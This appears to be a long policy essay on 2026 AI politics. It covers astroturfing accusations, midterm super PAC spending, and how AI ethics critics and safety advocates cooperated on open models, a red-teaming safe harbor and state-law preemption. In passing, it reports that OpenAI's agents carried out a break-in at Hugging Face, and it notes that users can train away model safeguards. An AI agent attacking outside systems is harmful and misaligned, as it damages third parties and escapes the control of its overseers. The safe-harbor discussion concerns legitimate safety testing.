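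Some of the best evidence of astroturfing in this dispute concerns Build American AI. In May 2026 WIRED reported that the group was paying TikTok creators to present Chinese AI as a threat. The next month the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, linked Build American AI to a set of fake social media accounts. One of them, called JonathanDoomer, posed as an opponent of AI and posted pro-Chinese opinions and memes that encouraged violence. If the Midas Project is right, the industry's side created a fake AI doomer. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

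OpenAI has also tried to find out who funds its critics. In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas about funding to several non-profits, including Encode and the Midas Project, because it wanted to know whether Musk was backing them. That was a fair question about a rival who was suing it, but a small group that could ignore the same question from a journalist has to hire lawyers to respond to a subpoena. The recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

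The funding charge also became campaign material. Leading the Future's first television advertisement against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety law, said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls this inaccurate. People associated with effective altruism had donated to Bores, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest.

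Public First, the network that Anthropic helps to fund, came to Bores's defence.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided when reported | 10 |
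| Spent on the Bores primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's figure is hard to reconcile with election filings. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC count of $39 million in spending up to 20 October by all the groups that want stronger safeguards, and about $34 million by Leading the Future. Late spending may explain some of the difference, and Public First may also have counted advertisements that did not have to appear in the filings.

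On either count, the safety side spent at least as much on these elections as its best-known opponent, so it was not the financial underdog. Leading the Future won a higher share of its races because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Its largest late gamble failed when Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina backed by an allied super PAC, lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the super PAC's spending on her race at $4.8 million, though other reports give lower sums.

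Bores lost too, by 39 percent to 35, even though his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future did to stop him. He blamed the industry's money, but since it spent less, either its advertisements were much better or voters had other reasons for their choice. Neither contest suggests that spending a few million dollars reliably changes what people think.

### Whether the money caused the distrust

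Sacks's comparison with China is weak evidence because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology that their government promotes. Other rich democracies are a better comparison. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reports the same figures of 83 percent for China and 39 percent for the United States, and puts Canada at 40 percent and the Netherlands at 36. If American donors had caused the low American figure by misleading the public, they would also have had to mislead Canadians and the Dutch to a similar degree.

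The timing doesn't fit well either. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether they feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who did rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. Most of the rise came in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Sacks could reply that the Future of Life Institute also published its letter calling for a pause in those months, and one yearly question can't separate the two effects. But opinion then stayed level for two years while safety donors gave more and began paying for reporters and videos.

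Concern was also about equally common among Republicans and Democrats in 2025, and 80 percent of adults told Gallup they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports both results. Irreplaceable did not exist yet, and ControlAI had only just started hiring creators. ControlAI's two big collaborations together had 3.4 million views. If every view had come from a different American adult, they would have reached a little over 1 percent of American adults.

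If the donors' campaign had created the distrust, people should be most afraid of what it warned about. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues had a similar result. These findings are more believable because campaigners had reason to hope for a different answer. They also suggest that a cynical campaigner would now talk about jobs and leave out extinction. The videos and walkouts of 2026 partly fit that strategy.

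By then opinion had hardened further. In the NBC exit poll at the November midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. In CNBC's survey, 63 percent of registered voters said they would oppose a data centre within ten miles of their homes, and 52 percent wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules. People who live near a planned data centre can worry about noise, water and electricity bills whether or not they know about longtermism.

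It is less clear how much voters cared. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. HR NEWS (2026) writes in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both can be true, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still rank many other issues above it. HR NEWS also cites an Intercept analysis finding that only 5 percent of the two main networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, so voters were not responding mainly to those networks' autumn advertising.

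Events probably explain more of the alarm than funding does. PauseAI, the international campaign to halt advanced AI, was getting about 100 volunteers a week after the Hugging Face break-in, twice as many as before. In the week of Coxon's warning it got 681, according to Formosa Deportiva. The later figure is weaker evidence, because campaigners helped spread the news of Coxon's resignation and PauseAI held protests in three cities that week. The doubling after the break-in is harder to attribute to campaigners' publicity, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and OpenAI announced that they had.

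The Pentagon's campaign did not reverse the trend. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown after the administration began attacking effective altruists. More alarming news came out in the same weeks, so the slogans may have reduced hostility a little while the news increased it by more.

Sacks's accusation is partly right, because without donors fewer Americans would probably have heard that AI might destroy humanity. In a Politico poll from that September, 63 percent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of doing so, a view that few people would have reached through concern about electricity bills. Donors paid for much of the early research on the risk, for many of the people who explained it to reporters, and lately for videos about it. But films about murderous robots are much older than Open Philanthropy, and the heads of the AI companies have issued the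 same warning. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruist conference in New York that October, praised the movement's pioneers, telling Agence France-Presse that without them "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously".

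## Where critics have worked together and with safety advocates

Critics of the donors and people who fear an AI catastrophe have sometimes asked for the same thing for different reasons. Constitutional lawyers call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people adopt a rule together without settling why it is right. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed using such agreements for AI policy. Stix had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Maas worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded.

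Stix and Maas think an agreement of this kind makes sense when people cannot resolve their disagreement soon and a practical problem is urgent. One example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different beliefs supported. In AI, an ethicist might want rules against automated disinformation to protect voters now. A longtermist might want the same rules because a society that cannot agree on facts will handle later dangers badly. They also suggest joint work on military AI, the publication of risky research, and software that manipulates people.

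They cite history as evidence that unity helps. Scientists who agreed on opposing missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them, while nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and lost a chance to shape policy. A few chosen cases can't show that unity explains the different outcomes, since the scientists with the easier problem may also have found it easier to agree.

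Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out where the agreement ends, and can cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. The agreements can also be too vague to commit anyone to anything, so Stix and Maas advise people to agree on something definite, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

### Open models

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, a large group of critics signed the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The signatories included Alondra Nelson, Deborah Raji, Joy Buolamwini and the AI Now Institute's Amba Kak, who work on present harms, and Arvind Narayanan, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who doubt the forecasts of catastrophe. The statement lists 82 names out of 1,821 signatures, and neither Gebru nor Bender is among the 82.

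The signatories called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight, proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm. They wanted more independent research, better tools for regulators to monitor large systems, and lower barriers for new companies. But they said they had different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so the statement does not answer the hardest question, whether a company should publish the weights of its most capable model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

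Eight of the 82 worked for Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face or Andreessen Horowitz, companies that develop, host or invest in open models. Someone tracing funding could use this to draw a map linking ethicists to companies that stood to profit. Such a map would not show that Meta had bought Buolamwini's opinion, and readers should be as cautious about maps of safety groups.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) was much more specific. Its 25 authors include Narayanan, Nelson, Seth Lazar and Joelle Pineau, then at Meta, and nine of the 25 are also on Mozilla's list. They agreed to judge open models by their "marginal risk", meaning the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models or existing tools such as web search.

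*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the method in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

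For bioterrorism, this means specifying who the attacker is and asking what that person could learn from a search engine. RAND's experiment and the later laboratory trial included that comparison, but the 2023 classroom exercise with chatbots did not.

Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and bioweapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. Some of the studies had seemed to contradict one another because they covered different steps. Because this finding is about weak evidence, a safety advocate could accept it and still worry. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that developers cannot take back published weights and that users can train away a model's safeguards. They expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Their judgement that automated searches for software flaws posed little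 marginal risk has probably aged worst, given what AI agents did to Hugging Face in 2026.

The critics mostly wanted restraint from government. In March 2024 Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether and how to regulate the publication of open models. Biden's executive order had required the Commerce Department to report on the subject. That agreement did not extend to every later dispute. The Mozilla statement contained no shared position on SB 1047 that Ng and LeCun could cite when they campaigned against the bill.

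### Protection for outside testers

The terms of service of leading AI companies forbid many of the tests that would show whether their products are safe. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce hate speech or ignore its safeguards can lose their account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. An artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem" repeatedly lost his account without warning or explanation.

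Longpre and colleagues asked companies for a legal promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. They also asked for a technical promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend such researchers, and to restore their accounts after a mistake. A company could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, so that it does not choose who examines it. It would also give up the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and protect users' privacy.

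These terms suit ethicists and safety researchers equally well. The same protection covers someone testing for racial bias and someone testing whether a model will help with weapons, so nobody has to decide which matters more. Researchers without contacts at the companies would gain the most, since Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff made it easier to get into its access programmes.

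The proposal leaves out criminal law, because a company cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. In some places, making certain kinds of images is a crime even when it is done to test a model. The proposal also covers only released products, so it would not have given outsiders access to the unreleased models that worry safety researchers most.

More than 100 experts backed the idea in an open letter that March, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The signatories included Raji, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the journalist Julia Angwin. The Federation of American Scientists says over 350 people eventually signed. The best-known signatories were critics and technical researchers rather than people who warn of extinction, so the letter is only modest evidence of an alliance between the two groups.

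The proposal had some effect. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety, though it left the limits unclear. In July 2023 the leading companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but almost a year later, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, few had done so. In 2025 Longpre led another proposal on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems.

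### Sceptics and forecasters

Critics and safety advocates agreed most clearly in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

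The essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 hosted by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had largely funded in its early years. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, one of the field's best-known sceptics, attended and got a hearing without having to give up his main argument.

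| Subject | What both sides accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI follow human values | Nobody has solved this, so it must not be the only defence | The "AI 2027" authors expect other defences to fail against superhuman systems |
| Critical systems | Today's AI must not control them by itself | The "AI 2027" authors might hand over some decisions later, after rigorous proof of safety |
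| Standard tests of ability | AI may soon match or beat experts on most of them | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| AI that improves itself | Doing this in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would lead to sudden, enormous gains |
| Oversight | Required transparency, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | No dispute stated |

The last row includes the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, which people who expect superintelligence now support. Both sides also wanted governments to hire people who understand AI. The advice to treat every AI system as possibly unsafe looks sensible after the Hugging Face break-in, whichever side's forecast is right.

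The essay is also unusually clear about where the two sides' agreement ends. Both think AI will be a normal technology until systems can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. In 2025 the three "AI 2027" authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they have explained why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find, but they still supported audits.

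But the list of shared policies has large gaps. Its eleven points do not include licences, a pause, limits on open models or the size at which a company's duties should begin. The list also omits discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and none of its authors is known mainly for work on those subjects. It shows that technical sceptics and safety forecasters can agree on oversight, but it contains little about the people Gebru and Bender worry about.

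### The Senate vote on state laws

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz wanted to use Trump's tax bill to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Microsoft and Meta made the ban a top priority, and David Sacks supported it from the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, faith leaders and more than 130 advocacy groups among the opponents of the ban. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* adds 17 Republican governors. One early opponent, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt certain laws. The changes included language on child safety and on a Tennessee law that stops AI from copying musicians' voices without their consent.

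IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell called the compromise "another giveaway to tech companies" and warned that a pause could affect state laws on civil rights. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell and two other senators in proposing to remove the ban. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the ban, because nearly all of its supporters must have abandoned it once the deal collapsed.

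Safety advocates had their own reason to oppose the ban, which could have blocked California's SB 53 as well as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It is much less clear how much they contributed to its defeat. Public Citizen credited consumer advocates, civil rights groups, state lawmakers and parents. Cruz blamed "outside interests", and PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that his list included China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups". Opposition from 17 governors in Cruz's own party would probably have mattered more than a few letters from safety groups.

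The coalition had to agree only on stopping the ban, not on which laws states should pass or what sort of federal law would justify overriding them. The question of federal law divided people in the 2026 dispute over the Great American AI Act. If Leicht is right that safety groups rejected the draft partly for the sake of an alliance with unions and child safety groups, the alliance had begun to influence what safety advocates asked for, which critics of their donors might count as progress.

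### How often researchers cross between the fields

These examples could be exceptions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published by 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard papers that were not about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

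Papers that matched only safety terms counted as safety, those that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics, and those that matched both counted as mixed. About 45 percent of the papers were safety, 46 percent were ethics, and only 9.5 percent were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. They reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field, so about 17 percent were between people in different fields.

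The 83.1 percent figure seems to cover only specialists and to leave out the 51 percent of the 4,564 regular authors who had worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also reported that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their own field. If nobody with a mixed record is involved, those percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields. That puts 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, within a single field.

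Roytburg and Miller's evidence that a few people connect the two fields is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics specialists, but the figure was still 52.9 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration must come from how academics collaborate in general, since a few people in any field have a very large number of co-authors.

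Another of their tests gives better evidence of a divide, though not an enormous one. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

The study also measures only one kind of cooperation. It leaves out preprints and journals, as well as the open letters, magazine essays and campaigns through which critics and safety advocates have mostly cooperated. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that would require a model to both resist misuse and treat groups fairly, and conference sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. They also cite broad support for the 2023 pause letter as common ground, although Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had publicly rejected its reasoning.

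### After the administration took up the charge

After the Trump administration began attacking effective altruists in September 2026, ethicists don't seem to have done much to welcome the administration as an ally or to defend their old opponents. Gebru spoke publicly twice that autumn, both times mainly about the companies.

In a 1 October interview reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru objected that AI companies were attempting "a ploy for regulatory capture" instead of facing liability under existing laws. In November, Duran asked in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) whether the story of a godlike AI was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. Gebru criticised technology executives' cult-like behaviour and the environmental harm from AI data centres, which she said were not really necessary.

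Some of this resembles what the Trump administration has said. Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, and Trump had called the warnings a hoax. But Gebru wants courts to hold the companies responsible and opposes their data centres, while Trump promotes the data centres and Sacks wants fewer rules. Their shared language is therefore a poor basis for an alliance.

It isn't a promising basis for an alliance with safety advocates either, because these advocates mostly want new laws on advanced AI, and Gebru complains that companies use talk of new laws to avoid existing ones. Liability could still bring the two camps together, since SB 1047 would have made developers pay for severe harm, but ethicists and safety groups do not seem to have responded jointly to the administration. The closest they came to a joint effort that autumn may have been the October student walkouts.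 A campaign with roots in AI safety called for a freeze on AI, and students working with a civil rights group protested about surveillance.

Meanwhile, some of what critics and safety advocates had agreed on was becoming official policy in a weaker form. At the end of September, the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House accord that promised internal controls and outside review. Narayanan, Kapoor and the "AI 2027" team had wanted governments to require transparency, but the accord is voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* called it real progress and warned that supporters of a ban on state AI laws would try again after the November elections. Such an attempt would give civil rights groups and safety advocates a reason to work together again, though the cooperation might end if Congress offered one of them a deal.
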